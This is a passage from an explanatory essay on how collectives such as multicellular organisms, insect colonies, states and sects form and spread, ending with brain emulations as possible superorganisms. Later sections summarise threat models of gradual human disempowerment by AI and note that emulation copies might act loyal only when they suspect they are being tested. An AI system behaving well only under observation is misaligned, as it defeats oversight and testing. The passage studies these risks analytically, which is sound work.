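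Muir's control hens lived alone, so his experiment did not compare the lines in the same conditions, but a later trial did. Poultry World's *breeding gentler layers maintain production* reports that mortality in communal cages at 58 weeks of age was 20% in the selected line, 54% in the control line and 89% in a commercial line. Commercial breeders had spent decades selecting mainly for production. But cagemates in Muir's experiment were sisters or half-sisters, so it shows what selection can do among groups of relatives. The hens also never came to depend on their cage groups.

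Experiments with yeast have come closer to producing a new kind of individual. Ratcliff and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental evolution of multicellularity*, grew ten populations of brewer's yeast, which normally lives as single cells. Every day they let the yeast settle briefly in a tube and used only what had sunk to the bottom to start the next culture. Clumps sink faster than single cells, and within 60 days snowflake-shaped clusters had taken over all ten populations. The clusters form because daughter cells fail to separate from their mothers. When a cluster gets large, a branch breaks off and starts another, so the clusters reproduce and remain close to clonal without any policing. Some clusters later evolved a higher rate of cell death, which the researchers interpreted as a way to create weak points where branches could break off.

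Bozdag and colleagues (2023), in *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity*, continued this kind of selection for 600 days. In the five populations that grew without using oxygen, the clusters became about 20,000 times larger and visible to the naked eye. Their cells grew longer and their branches tangled together, which made the clusters about 10,000 times tougher. Populations that used oxygen stayed microscopic, because oxygen reaches only the outer cells of a large cluster.

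These yeasts became collectives because the researchers selected for sinking. Without the daily settling, single cells grow faster than clusters. Brewer's yeast also descends from many-celled fungi, so the change may have been easier for it than for a lineage that had always been single-celled.

The bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* illustrates the problem of cheats more directly. In an unshaken vial, mutants that overproduce a sticky polymer form a mat at the surface, where there is the most oxygen. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Evolution of multicellularity*, making the polymer puts each cell at a disadvantage, but the benefits of belonging to the mat outweigh it. Cells that stop making the polymer then multiply inside the mat and weaken it until it sinks.

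Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014), in *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*, compared two ways for such mats to reproduce. In one treatment, a mat could leave descendants only by producing cheats, which then had to produce a new mat. In the other, the researchers removed the cheats and founded each new mat from polymer-producing cells. In both, descendants of successful mats replaced those that died out. Where mats reproduced through cheats, cells evolved a switch between the two types, and the mats became better at leaving daughter mats even as their cells grew less well. Neither change occurred where the researchers removed the cheats. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* compares these cheats to a germ line, the cells of a body that produce eggs and sperm.

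Hammerschmidt, Rainey and colleagues described the result of their 2014 experiment as a "decoupling" of the group's fitness from that of its cells. Both later joined Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues (2022) in rejecting that reading, in *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality*. They argue that cells and mats must be equally fit if one counts a cell's descendants over the mat's whole life cycle, including those in daughter mats. A cell that divides slowly today may still have more descendants after ten cycles. On this view, evolution changed which of the cells' traits trade off against each other, and the cells sacrificed no long-run fitness.

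### Selection inside the collective

The cells in a body vary, divide at different rates and pass on their mutations, so they meet Lewontin's conditions for selection. Martincorena and colleagues (2015), in *High burden and pervasive positive selection of somatic mutations in normal human skin*, sequenced healthy eyelid skin from four people and found that 18% to 32% of the cells carried a mutation that had helped cells with it to spread. Cancer is the later stage of this process, when a line of cells has accumulated enough of these mutations to invade other tissue.

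Bodies have several defences against cancer. Most cells divide only when their neighbours signal them to, damaged cells destroy themselves, and the immune system kills many that do not. *Potential Mechanisms for Cancer Resistance in Elephants* (Abegglen et al., 2015) estimated that under 5% of elephants die of cancer, compared with 11% to 25% of people, even though elephants have about 100 times as many cells that could become cancerous. This may be because elephants have at least 20 copies of *TP53*, a gene that makes damaged cells stop dividing or die, while people have one.

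These defences only need to hold long enough for the host to reproduce. A tumour normally dies with its host, while the host's children each start again from a single cell. The contagious tumours of dogs and Tasmanian devils are rare exceptions.

In insect colonies, the equivalent of a tumour is a worker that breeds for itself. Most worker ants, bees and wasps have ovaries, and in many species they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Whether other workers should tolerate this depends on how many mates the queen has had. Because of the way these insects inherit their genes, a worker's relatedness to her brothers is always 1/4. If the queen has mated equally with $n$ males, the worker's relatedness to another worker's son is

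$$\frac{1}{8} + \frac{1}{4n}.$$

If the queen mates once, a worker's average relatedness to other workers' sons is 3/8, compared with 1/4 to her brothers, so workers should prefer nephews to brothers. Relatedness to nephews falls to 1/4 with two mates and 0.15 with ten, so when the queen has more than two mates, workers do better to destroy each other's eggs and let the queen's survive. Honeybee queens mate with many males, and their workers police so efficiently that, as West and colleagues put it, selection favours workers that do not even try to reproduce. Monogamy seems to have helped colonies form, while multiple mating later helped some suppress conflict. Selection can also favour policing under single mating if egg-laying workers neglect enough of their other work.

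In *Melipona* bees, individuals can choose their own role. A honeybee larva becomes a queen only if the workers give it a special diet, but a *Melipona* larva can develop into a queen without their help. Between 5% and 14% of females do so, far more than a colony can use, and the colony survives but loses their labour.

Policing can also fail completely. In 1990, South African beekeepers moved Cape honeybees north into the range of another subspecies. Cape workers can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into females, and one worker's clones began to spread through the northern colonies like a contagious tumour. *Parasitic Cape honeybee workers, Apis mellifera capensis, evade policing* (Martin et al., 2002) reports that host workers fail to destroy the clones' eggs. The clones multiply, do little work and kill the colony, then move on to others.

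### What the collectives took over

If collectives generally outcompete individuals, they should by now hold most of the resources available to life. One way to check is to compare their biomass. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates the mass of carbon in each major group of organisms. The figure for ants comes from *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (Schultheiss et al., 2022).

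| Group | Carbon, billions of tonnes | Usual form |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 450 | Many-celled |
| Bacteria | 70 | Single cells |
| Fungi | 12 | Mostly many-celled |
| Archaea | 7 | Single cells |
| Protists | 4 | Mostly single cells |
| Animals | 2 | Many-celled |
| Humans (included in animals) | 0.06 | Many-celled |
| Ants (included in animals) | 0.012 | Many-celled, in colonies |
| Wild mammals and birds (included in animals) | 0.009 | Many-celled |

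Multicellular organisms make up about 85% of Earth's biomass, and nearly all of that is plants. But the estimate for bacteria could be wrong by a factor of ten, and at the upper end of that range bacteria would outweigh all other life combined. Much of the plant biomass is also wood, which does little besides store carbon.

The result is much closer when measured by how much carbon photosynthesis turns into living matter each year. *Primary production of the biosphere* (Field et al., 1998) estimates that the oceans account for about 46% of the total. Drifting single cells produce most of the oceans' share, although their total mass is less than a hundredth that of land plants. Trees dominate on land because they can grow above their neighbours and take the light. The open sea has nothing to root in, and a small cell absorbs scarce nutrients more easily than a large body.

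Insect colonies have also had only partial success. Ants outweigh all wild birds and mammals together, but they make up only about 6% of the mass of land arthropods, the group that includes insects, spiders and mites. Colonies do much better in some places. In *The Ants* (1990), Hölldobler and Wilson cite a survey of Amazonian rainforest in which ants and termites made up about a third of all animal biomass. Only a small minority of insect species form such colonies. Counts compiled by Hughes and colleagues add up to fewer than 18,000 eusocial species, while biologists have described about a million insect species.

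Colonies seem to do best where they have a lasting resource to defend. According to Wilson's *One Giant Leap* (2008), every species in the earliest stages of eusociality protects a lasting, defensible resource, which is always a nest with dependable food within reach. A colony can guard such a site day and night and still send out foragers. A solitary fly that lays its eggs on a carcass has no use for guards, because the carcass will be gone in weeks.

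None of these figures shows that collectives drove out the individuals that came before them. Trees mostly filled space that no single cell had ever used. Bodies also created new habitats for single cells, such as animal guts. Free-living relatives of the bacteria that became mitochondria are still abundant in the sea. In most cases, collectives took over some ways of living and left others to individuals, which kept the advantages of multiplying quickly and needing little.

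### Rare, seldom reversed and selectively recorded

Life is at least 3.5 billion years old, and the complex cell seems to have evolved only once. Complex bodies with many cell types evolved five times, in animals, plants, fungi, red algae and brown algae. Eusociality has evolved more often. Hughes and colleagues' table lists about 34 origins, but half of those are in aphids and together produced only about 50 species. Ants and termites, with one origin each, account for more than 80% of all eusocial species.

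Transitions are rare because several unlikely conditions have to coincide. The group must form in a way that keeps its members closely related, or bind unrelated partners to reproduce together. Living together must also be an advantage from the start, before any division of labour has evolved. Selection also acts faster among members than among groups, since a cell may divide hundreds of times in the life of one body.

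Once members of a collective have lost the abilities needed to live alone, going back is difficult. A worker ant that cannot mate would need to regain several abilities at once. Where members keep those abilities, reversals are common. Workers in the eusocial sweat bees can still mate, and Danforth (2002), in *Evolution of sociality in a primitively eusocial lineage of bees*, inferred that sweat bees have returned to solitary life as many as 12 times. Even old transitions can partly reverse. Some parasites have lost their mitochondria, and several lines of fungi, including the ancestors of brewer's yeast, have returned to living mainly as single cells.

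Collectives could accumulate through this asymmetry alone, even if they competed no better than individuals. Suppose that in every million years one single-celled lineage in 10,000 became a collective, that none ever went back, and that both kinds branched and died out at the same rates. After 3.5 billion years, about 30% of lineages would be collectives. This reasoning applies less to collectives whose members can easily return to living independently.

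The available cases are also a biased sample. Collectives that formed and soon died out rarely leave fossils, and those that broke up again are hard to distinguish from lineages that never formed groups. Fisher, Shik and Boomsma think their data undercount species that are only sometimes multicellular, because biologists still classify many of them as single-celled. Obligately multicellular species tend to be larger, easier to see and better studied.

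Survivorship bias also affects what biologists can infer about internal conflict. Colonies and bodies that cheats destroyed early left no descendants, so nearly every old collective alive today has effective defences against cheats. Honeybees have had tens of millions of years to evolve policing, so biologists can infer little from their success about the odds facing a new group without it.

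## Which human organisations have lasted and spread, and why?

Human organisations are young compared with animal bodies and ant colonies. In his 2005 lecture *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, the anthropologist Robert Carneiro dates the first political units of more than one village to about 5000 BC. Members can also leave human organisations more easily. People marry out, change employers and emigrate, taking their genes with them, so neighbouring groups differ little genetically. Customs mix much less, so neighbours can exchange members for centuries and still live by different rules. Khan, in *Unitary mindfulness in collective action*, points out that when women marry into a dominant culture, their children often grow up with the language and values of their fathers' people.

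Cultural group selection is the spread of some groups' customs at the expense of others'. It can happen when one group destroys another, but also without killing, when a group absorbs another's members or is successful enough that others copy it.

Groups can also use punishment to make it worthwhile for members to follow a custom that would otherwise be against their interests. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* (Handley and Mathew, 2020) reports that among the Turkana, who herd cattle in northern Kenya, a warrior who shows cowardice in a raid can expect his age-mates to beat and fine him. If the penalty outweighs the danger of fighting, it works like policing in an insect colony, and bravery can spread as long as it helps the group at least a little.

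### Clans that die out

The best-known figures on how often groups disappear come from New Guinea. *Can group-functional behaviors evolve by cultural group selection?* (Soltis, Boyd and Richerson, 1995) collected anthropologists' records of warfare there. Turchin reports in *The New Guinea Puzzle* that between 1.6% and 31.3% of clans died out per generation, depending on the people studied, with a median of 16.7%. Among the Mae Enga of the highlands, the figure was 18% every 25 years. A clan typically ended when it lost a war and most of its members went to live with relatives in other clans.

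Soltis and colleagues concluded that a single helpful custom would need about 500 to 1,000 years to spread in this way. A rough calculation gives a similar result. If only clans without the custom die out, at 16.7% a generation, and the surviving clans of both kinds refill the empty places in proportion to their numbers, the custom spreads from a tenth of all clans to nine-tenths in about 24 generations, or 600 years. At the lowest recorded extinction rate, it takes about 6,800 years. Both figures are too low, because clans with helpful customs lose wars too. Extinction is therefore too slow to explain a reform that spreads within a lifetime, though it could have helped to build states over several millennia. Imitation can be much faster, because a clan can copy its neighbour without first losing a war.

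Turchin argues that even these extinction rates overstate the strength of selection. The clans that destroyed one another mostly belonged to the same language group and shared most of their customs, so replacing one with another changed little. Whole language groups rarely disappeared, and the island still has more than 1,000 languages. Turchin attributes this to the mountains and dense forest, which kept wars small. By contrast, Iranian, Turkic and Mongolic speakers each spread over thousands of kilometres of open Eurasian steppe and displaced earlier languages.

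### Customs and genes compared

How much groups differ matters as much as how often they die. Hamilton's rule, rearranged, gives the condition for a costly trait to spread:

$$\frac{\text{gain to the group}}{\text{cost to the individual}} \;>\; \frac{1-F_{ST}}{F_{ST}}.$$

Here $F_{ST}$ is the share of the variation that lies between groups, which is also the relatedness within them. The gain is $b-c$ and the cost is $c$.

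*Culture rather than genes provides greater scope* (Bell, Richerson and McElreath, 2009) estimated cultural $F_{ST}$, the share of variation that lies between groups, for neighbouring countries from the World Values Survey, an international poll of attitudes and beliefs, and compared it with genetic estimates. Khan reports that, with the median figures, selection between groups favours a trait that harms the individual but helps the group only if the group's gain is more than 14.15 times the individual's loss for a cultural trait, or 311.5 times for a genetic one. These thresholds correspond to an $F_{ST}$ of about 0.066 for culture and 0.003 for genes.

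Bell and colleagues acknowledge that modern nations may be a poor guide to the small bands of the last Ice Age. The economist Samuel Bowles had used a genetic $F_{ST}$ of 0.076 for such bands, which would lower the threshold to about 12. Genetic group selection between bands would then have been about as easy as cultural group selection is between modern countries. Bell and colleagues doubt that neighbouring bands differed so much, but they concede that there is little evidence from that period.

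To look for the effect on behaviour, Handley and Mathew asked 759 people from four Kenyan herding peoples about 49 social norms and what someone should do in 16 imagined situations, such as whether to help an injured stranger. Cultural $F_{ST}$ ranged from 0.087 to 0.215 between peoples but was at most 0.058 between clans or territorial sections of the same people. When cultural $F_{ST}$ rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the chance that a person would endorse cooperating with the stranger fell by almost half. Differences in norms about raiding had the strongest effect, as one would expect if selection had happened through war.

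Handley and Mathew's result fits cultural group selection but does not rule out other causes. Cultural difference and geographic distance were so closely correlated (0.93) that it is hard to separate their effects, though distance had no significant effect in the model. People also described what they approved of, which may differ from what they do. The Rendille were more willing to cooperate with the Samburu, a stronger people whose friendship they need, than with other Rendille clans. Handley and Mathew suggest that elders may have agreed on this cooperation through discussion, in which case it came from foresight rather than from selection, which would have taken centuries.

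Like the classical Hamilton's rule, the $F_{ST}$ condition fits cases in which each cooperator adds the same benefit. *Why cultural distance can promote* treats these cases as a particularly simple form of conflict between individual and group. If a group does best with a mixture of types, such as bold and cautious members, larger differences between groups can make groups do worse, because more of them then consist almost entirely of one type.

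### From half a million polities to 193

Carneiro estimates that about half a million independent political units existed in 1500 BC, most of them single villages. By 2005 there were 193. He calls this trend irresistible and thinks it points to a single world state, which might take "hundreds of years, maybe thousands" to form. Between his two counts, the number of units halved on average about every 310 years. If that rate continued, only one unit would be left by about 4350.

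Carneiro's explanation is that defeated villages could not leave. In the Amazon, a village that lost a war could clear new forest and live about as well as before. The farmland of coastal Peru lay in narrow valleys between desert, mountains and sea, so the losers had to stay and submit. Good farming was not enough by itself. The Kuikuru of central Brazil, with whom Carneiro lived, grew more food per unit of land or labour than the Inca, but they lived in one independent village of about 145 people, while the Inca ruled some ten million.

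Conquest also left the new units fragile. A conquering chief usually left the defeated chiefs in office, and they rebelled when they could, as happened in the chiefdom of Coosa in what is now Georgia in about 1560. Powhatan, who ruled 163 villages in Virginia when the English arrived, replaced defeated chiefs with his own brothers, half-brothers and sons, which strengthened a large group by making its leaders more closely related.

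The political scientists Taagepera and Nemčok repeated the extrapolation with better measures in *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* (2024). They use an "effective number" of states, which gives large states more weight. If one state had half of the world's people and fifty others had 1% each, the effective number would be just under four. The trend over 5,000 years reaches one state in about the year 3700 when states are measured by area and about 5000 when measured by population. Combining these trends with the size of the largest states gives 4600. They warn that such projections are not predictions and that a single century has often transformed the number and size of states.

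The long decline has also been interrupted by reversals. The United Nations had 51 founding members in 1945 and has 193 now, mainly because empires broke up. *State Death* (Fazal, 2007) finds that conquest removed dozens of states from the map after 1816 but almost none after 1945, so the process behind much of the earlier decline has nearly stopped. *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses* describes a longer record in which large polities repeatedly rise and fall, with an occasional surge to a new maximum size. If fear of rivals helps to hold states together, a final merger into one world state would remove that fear and make the state harder to hold together.

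Several theories compete with Carneiro's. Some scholars think that large states arose to organise irrigation or trade, others that they arose from class conflict or war. Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, tested 17 possible causes, in more than 100,000 combinations, against Seshat, a databank of past societies. The best model combined rising agricultural productivity with new military technology, above all iron weapons and cavalry. *Evolution of Complex Hierarchical Societies* (2009) had proposed that war between groups selects for larger hierarchies. A separate study by Currie, Turchin and colleagues (2020) found more large societies near the Eurasian steppe, where mounted warfare was most intense, and in places where people had farmed for longest. A high natural potential for farming made no difference. The two results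 are compatible, because land with high potential can support an army only when people farm it productively.

The weakness of this work is its data. Historians know little about many early societies, so researchers have to decide how to code the gaps. Whitehouse, Turchin and others published a study in 2019 that used Seshat to argue that complex societies came before moralising gods. They retracted it in 2021, after critics showed that the result depended on treating missing records as evidence that people did not believe in such gods. A test of weapons may suffer less from this problem, since iron leaves more physical evidence than beliefs do, but it could still be biased because large states leave more evidence of every kind.

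Even if these counts are right, they show only that large collectives replaced small ones. The villagers of 1500 BC already lived in groups, as did their ancestors, so the record contains no competition between states and people who lived alone.

### How long organisations last

Few individual organisations have lasted long, even in forms that spread widely. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) tracked more than 25,000 publicly traded North American firms from 1950 to 2009. About half were bought by other firms or otherwise disappeared within ten years of entering the data. The risk was similar across industries and did not change with age, so a firm that had lasted fifty years was as likely to disappear in the next year as one that had lasted five. If half disappeared every ten years, only about 24 of 25,000 firms would remain after a century.

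It is surprising that age made no difference, because if some firms were reliably better than others, the weak ones would fail first and the average risk among the survivors would drop. Either firms differ little in lasting quality, or they lose their advantages about as fast as selection removes the weakest. Both possibilities suggest that selection improves the design of firms slowly. But a firm's methods may survive in the company that buys it, much as the members of a beaten Mae Enga clan survived among their relatives.

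Listed companies are also not typical of all firms. Kongō Gumi, a Japanese temple builder, traced its founding to 578 and stayed independent until another builder absorbed it in 2006. If all firms had a half-life of ten years, we would not expect any to last that long. A small family business in a steady trade has fewer ways to grow than a listed company, but no outside shareholders can sell it.

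States appear to become more fragile with age. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) applied the same kind of analysis to hundreds of premodern states and found that the risk of a state ending rose steeply over its first two centuries, then levelled off. They suggest possible reasons including environmental damage, growing complexity, and elites that take an increasing share for themselves. The last resembles what happens to cooperators in a group that goes too long without splitting.

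The rise in risk may be partly an illusion. Historians are less likely to know of a state that collapsed after ten years than of one that lasted two centuries, which makes young states look safer than they were. The end of a state is also partly a matter of definition, because a new dynasty may keep the old officials, taxes and laws.

Some long-lived organisations have rules that stop members from turning offices into family property. The Catholic Church has lasted far longer than most states, and its ban on marriage for most priests helps to keep church land and posts from passing to their children. The ban also means that the Church has to recruit each generation of priests from outside the clergy, although a priest, unlike a worker ant, can leave and have a family.

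### Communities that spread by births

Some communities have grown quickly by having many children and keeping most of them, rather than through conquest, purchase or conversion. The Young Center at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania counted about 178,000 Amish people in North America in 2000 and about 400,000 in 2024, a rate that doubles the population roughly every 20 years. Very few of them are converts. Amish couples have about six children on average, and roughly 85% of the children join the church as adults. At those rates, the population multiplies by 2.55 each generation. With the same birth rate, it would shrink if fewer than a third of the children joined.

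The insularity of these communities therefore matters. Distinctive dress, a separate dialect and an education that ends at about fourteen make it harder to leave. Strict rules may also discourage people who would take more than they give. *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) compared 83 nineteenth-century American communes and found that religious communes with more demanding requirements lasted longer, but that such requirements made no difference among secular communes.

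The Hutterites, who hold their property in common, also reproduce as groups. When a colony grows to around 150 people, it buys land and splits. The members draw up two lists balanced by age, sex and skill, everybody packs, and a lottery decides which half leaves (Wilson and Sober, 1994, *Reintroducing group selection to the human behavioral sciences*). Nobody knows in advance which half will go, so nobody can arrange a better place by joining the stronger half. The lottery is much like the even chance that each copy of a gene has of entering an egg.

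The Shakers, another American sect, shared property and worked hard but forbade sex, so they relied on converts and adopted children for new members. They shrank from several thousand in the nineteenth century to a handful today.

If the Amish kept doubling at the present rate, they would outnumber today's world population in about three centuries. Like the forecast of a world state in 4350, this assumes that a trend will continue. Farmland is running short in the older Amish settlements, and Hutterite women, who averaged about ten children in the mid-twentieth century, now have far fewer. Both groups are pacifist and depend on the armies, courts and markets of the countries they live in. Among the clans of highland New Guinea, they would probably have lost their land. Their share of population is growing much faster than their share of wealth or military power, so whether they are winning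 depends on which of these one measures.

### Are human societies superorganisms?

In *Psychological and Sociological Pre-Adaptations of Humans to the Transition to Superorganisms* (2019), the psychologist Selin Kesebir argues that people can form superorganisms. She lists five properties of a superorganism, all of which she thinks human groups can display: communication that integrates its members, the ability to act as one, little heritable variation within the group, a common fate, and ways to settle conflicts in the group's favour.

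Language and ritual help people communicate, while loyalty and respect for leaders help them act together. Shame, gossip and punishment restrain those who put themselves first. People also copy members of their own group far more than outsiders. In one experiment Kesebir cites, psychology students went along with a wrong answer 58% of the time when it came from other psychology students, but only 8% when it came from students of ancient history.

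War brings out these traits most strongly, because defeat threatens everyone. Kesebir argues that outside danger activates people's capacity to act like a superorganism, while peace and plenty relax it. Approval of President George W. Bush rose from 51% to 90% within weeks of the September 2001 attacks. Soldiers have also knowingly died for their comrades, and a group whose members are ready to do so meets this reference's definition of a superorganism for as long as they remain ready.

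The evidence against comparing human groups to ant colonies is strongest for the two properties that matter most to selection. Kesebir concedes that human groups lack the relatedness of ant colonies and that their members' reproductive interests overlap little. She replies that culture makes people alike and that monogamy and food sharing even out their chances of reproducing. But a soldier who shares his comrades' language, religion and opinions can still gain by letting them face danger first, because conformity doesn't make them his relatives. States have relied on conscription and harsh penalties for desertion, which they would hardly need if their soldiers had no interests of their own.

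Human societies do not meet West and colleagues' conditions for a transition in individuality either. A person can belong to a church, a firm and a nation at once, and can leave any of them. Most human organisations are therefore better described as alliances that can briefly become superorganisms, usually under threat.

### Did organisations serve people because they needed them?

Many states now educate their citizens, protect some of their rights and let them vote. People may have won these benefits because rulers came to see them as morally right. States that treated people well may also have gained better workers, more tax revenue and more willing soldiers, and so outcompeted states that did not. If so, good treatment could disappear once it no longer helps states compete.

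MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2024), in *Anarchy as Architect*, model how competition shapes states' internal structure. In their model, technology determines which structure makes a state most competitive. States can keep structures that reduce their power while competition is weak, but when it is strong they must adopt the most competitive structure or risk losing to states that have, whatever the effect on their citizens. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, MacInnes has also argued that technological competition can push states to reduce protections for their people, and has compared this prospect with past episodes.

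A much simpler model shows how this could happen. Let a state spend a fraction $s$ of its output on its citizens' welfare and the rest on power. Suppose that its output is proportional to $s^a$, where $a$ measures how far production depends on healthy, educated and willing people. The state's power is then proportional to

$$(1-s)\,s^{a},$$

which is greatest when $s = a/(1+a)$. If $a$ is 0.6, the most powerful state spends 37.5% of its output on its citizens. If machines do most of the work and $a$ falls to 0.1, the figure drops to 9%, and it reaches zero when people contribute nothing. A state that kept spending 37.5% after $a$ fell to 0.1 would have about 21% less power than the strongest possible rival. Under a strong defensive advantage, where holding resources costs much less than seizing them, it might survive that gap indefinitely. If attackers usually win, it might not.

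Liam Patell, a researcher at the governance institute GovAI, answered MacInnes at the same workshop with a model from evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread according to the rewards they earn against one another. He argued that citizen welfare can survive under certain conditions, such as when only two states compete. This may be because two states can watch each other and match any cut in welfare, so neither gains by cutting first, while many states would find it harder to watch everyone. But competition between only two states could also be harsher, because any loss to one improves the other's relative position.

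Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to AI in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without people. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. If AI systems replaced human workers, people would lose wages, then much of their influence as consumers, and eventually their importance to the state.

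Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, which get their income from oil or similar sources and need little tax from their citizens. Such governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and ignore most other people. AI could also weaken the remaining checks on rulers. Soldiers and police can refuse orders or let a government fall, but automated forces might not, and better surveillance could stop a revolt before it began.

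Humans can lose influence to AI even if no AI system seeks power. Firms that insist on human decisions lose to firms that do not, and states face the same pressure from other states. Companies enriched by AI can then lobby against rules that would protect human jobs, so losing influence in one area makes it harder to keep in another. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable while most economic activity stops being about them, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer afford land, energy or food.

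People might lose influence before AI systems compete on their own. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. If these teams outperform people working alone but their output reflects the members' values less faithfully, economically important work could drift away from human values while humans still appear to be doing it.

The historical half of this argument is weaker than it looks, because needing people does not always mean treating them well. Domar (1970), in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom*, argued that landowners had the most reason to use force to keep workers from leaving where land was plentiful and labour scarce. Russian lords, for example, made peasants serfs because they needed their labour. Being needed gave people leverage mainly when they could also leave, organise or fight.

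Political institutions can also outlast the conditions that produced them. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one after oil made its government rich. Pensioners in many countries do little paid work and no fighting, but governments still spend heavily on them because they vote. These cases show that a government's need for people's work or military service is not the only thing that protects them, but they are mild tests. Norway still relies on its citizens' work and taxes, and its allies help defend it.

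Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat technology as the driver of events and leave out most of what societies do in response. He argues that the feedback loops they describe only make matters worse, whereas real societies also produce strikes, new parties, bans and revolts. He expects the anticipation of advanced AI to provoke major conflict before the technology has taken over, which could redirect or reverse the process.

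This objection makes a smooth slide less likely, but resistance within a country does not end competition between countries. A state that bans automated workers may still fall behind one that welcomes them. Jedlička's argument is strongest if resistance spreads to most rivals at about the same time, or if states can fall behind without serious harm.

Disempowerment would also have to be permanent to be as serious as Kulveit and colleagues fear. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the means to change the rules, and calls a loss of influence permanent only if all realistic ways of restoring it are also gone. A parliament that had handed budgeting to AI systems could still take it back if enough officials knew how to write a budget without them, the army would obey parliament, and rival states gave it time to relearn the work.

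## Would copies of one mind form superorganisms?

Human groups are less unified than ant colonies mainly because their members have separate reproductive interests and can leave. Emulations of people's brains might differ in both respects. Anyone who can run an emulation can also save, copy and delete it, and a fresh copy has the same memories and loyalties as its original. Shulman argues that lineages whose copies accept deletion for a shared aim could do far more with the same computers than lineages whose copies refuse it. He thinks most emulations in a competitive market would end up as members of such superorganisms.

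### What a lineage gains if its copies accept deletion

People do their best work for only part of the day because they get tired, bored and distracted, and have to sleep. An employer could save an emulation's state at regular intervals, find the state in which it worked best, and start a copy from that state for each short task. Deleting the copy afterwards would free the computer for the next one. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) of *The Age of Em*, a book about emulations by the economist Robin Hanson, gives the example of a surgeon who sleeps well once. Each copy operates until it begins to tire, finishes with its patient, and is replaced by another copy started from the same well-rested state. If the surgeon would otherwise have worked eight hours a day, the hospital gets three times as many operations from the same computer.

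Shulman expects this method to multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, estimates the saving at a factor of two or three. For a longer job, one copy could learn what the job requires and then be copied, with each new copy doing part of the job.

A lineage can make this gain only once, so Shulman puts more weight on training, where gains accumulate. A lineage could put thousands or millions of copies through different courses, test them all, and use the best as the template for the next round. It could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Most alterations would leave a copy impaired or mentally ill, so the research depends on copies that accept deletion when an experiment fails.

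Suppose that trained copies differ in skill with a standard deviation of 5%, and that the tests measure skill exactly. The best of a thousand copies will be about 16% better than average, and the best of a million about 24%. Making a thousand times as many copies increases the gain by only half, while five rounds of selection with a thousand copies each would double the lineage's skill if the spread stayed the same. Rivals could borrow any discovery that works on all minds, but discoveries that depend on the quirks of one mind would stay with its lineage. Shulman expects the lead of superorganisms to grow with the number of discoveries that rivals can't use.

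A lineage could produce copies with known loyalties by putting a mind through psychological tests and staged situations, observing its software directly, and copying a saved version that passed. Experience would gradually change these copies, but members of a superorganism could agree to be deleted after a limited time, before their values had drifted far.

Staged situations may be a poor test of loyalty, though. Hanson expects emulations in unusual circumstances to suspect they are in a simulation and so behave especially loyally. A copy that passes may only have shown how it acts when it thinks someone is watching. Inspecting the software directly would avoid this problem, but nobody yet knows how to read loyalty from a model of a brain.

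### Why a copy might accept deletion

Shulman's argument requires only a few good workers who accept deletion, because the market would copy those few. Some might accept it because of how they think about survival. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is "Relation R", which consists of psychological connectedness and continuity. Connectedness means direct links, such as remembering an experience, and continuity means overlapping chains of strong connectedness. Someone who holds this view might think that deleting a copy made last night and replacing it with another copy from last night is no worse than forgetting an evening out.

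Shulman cites a 2009 survey of philosophers on Parfit's teletransporter, a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer that the traveller dies. Shulman notes that the teletransporter leaves a successor, whereas a deleted copy leaves only siblings. A sibling from the same saved state lacks whatever the deleted copy experienced after the split. On Parfit's view, losing an hour of experience is therefore easy to accept, but losing ten years is much harder.

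Other copies might accept deletion because of what they value. A soldier who would die for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects and commitments. Someone who cares only about good results might agree to be replaced by a copy that would achieve more.

Even a selfish mind has a reason to produce unselfish descendants. Suppose a mind, A, is about to split into two copies, B and C, and cares equally about both. A will want B and C to care about each other as much as about themselves, since any effort they put into rivalry would be a loss from A's point of view. A could use the training methods to ensure this. Selection would also favor it, because fresh copies have a relatedness of 1.

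Relatedness alone would probably produce less cohesive groups. *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, an essay on the website gwern.net, imagines families of cloned humans who share their genes but grow up separately. It predicts strong solidarity, perhaps even honour codes under which members who fail kill themselves to free resources for the family, but nothing as extreme as among eusocial insects. A cloned human takes years to replace and loses all their experience at death, whereas an emulation restored from a file saved that morning loses only a few hours of experience.

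### How a small advantage decides who can pay for hardware

An emulation exists only while somebody pays for a computer to run it. As long as a copy earns more than its computer costs to rent, somebody will profit from making another. Copying continues until falling wages meet rising rents. This is the Malthusian limit, and emulations could reach it very quickly because copies can start as adults.

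Suppose two lineages rent computers in the same market. At the going price for work, copies of one earn 1.00 per hour of computing and copies of the other earn 1.10.

| Rent per hour | Left over from 1.00 | Left over from 1.10 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | Both lineages expand at similar rates |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.15 | The better lineage has three times as much to spend on new copies |
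| 1.05 | −0.05 | 0.05 | The weaker lineage runs at a loss |
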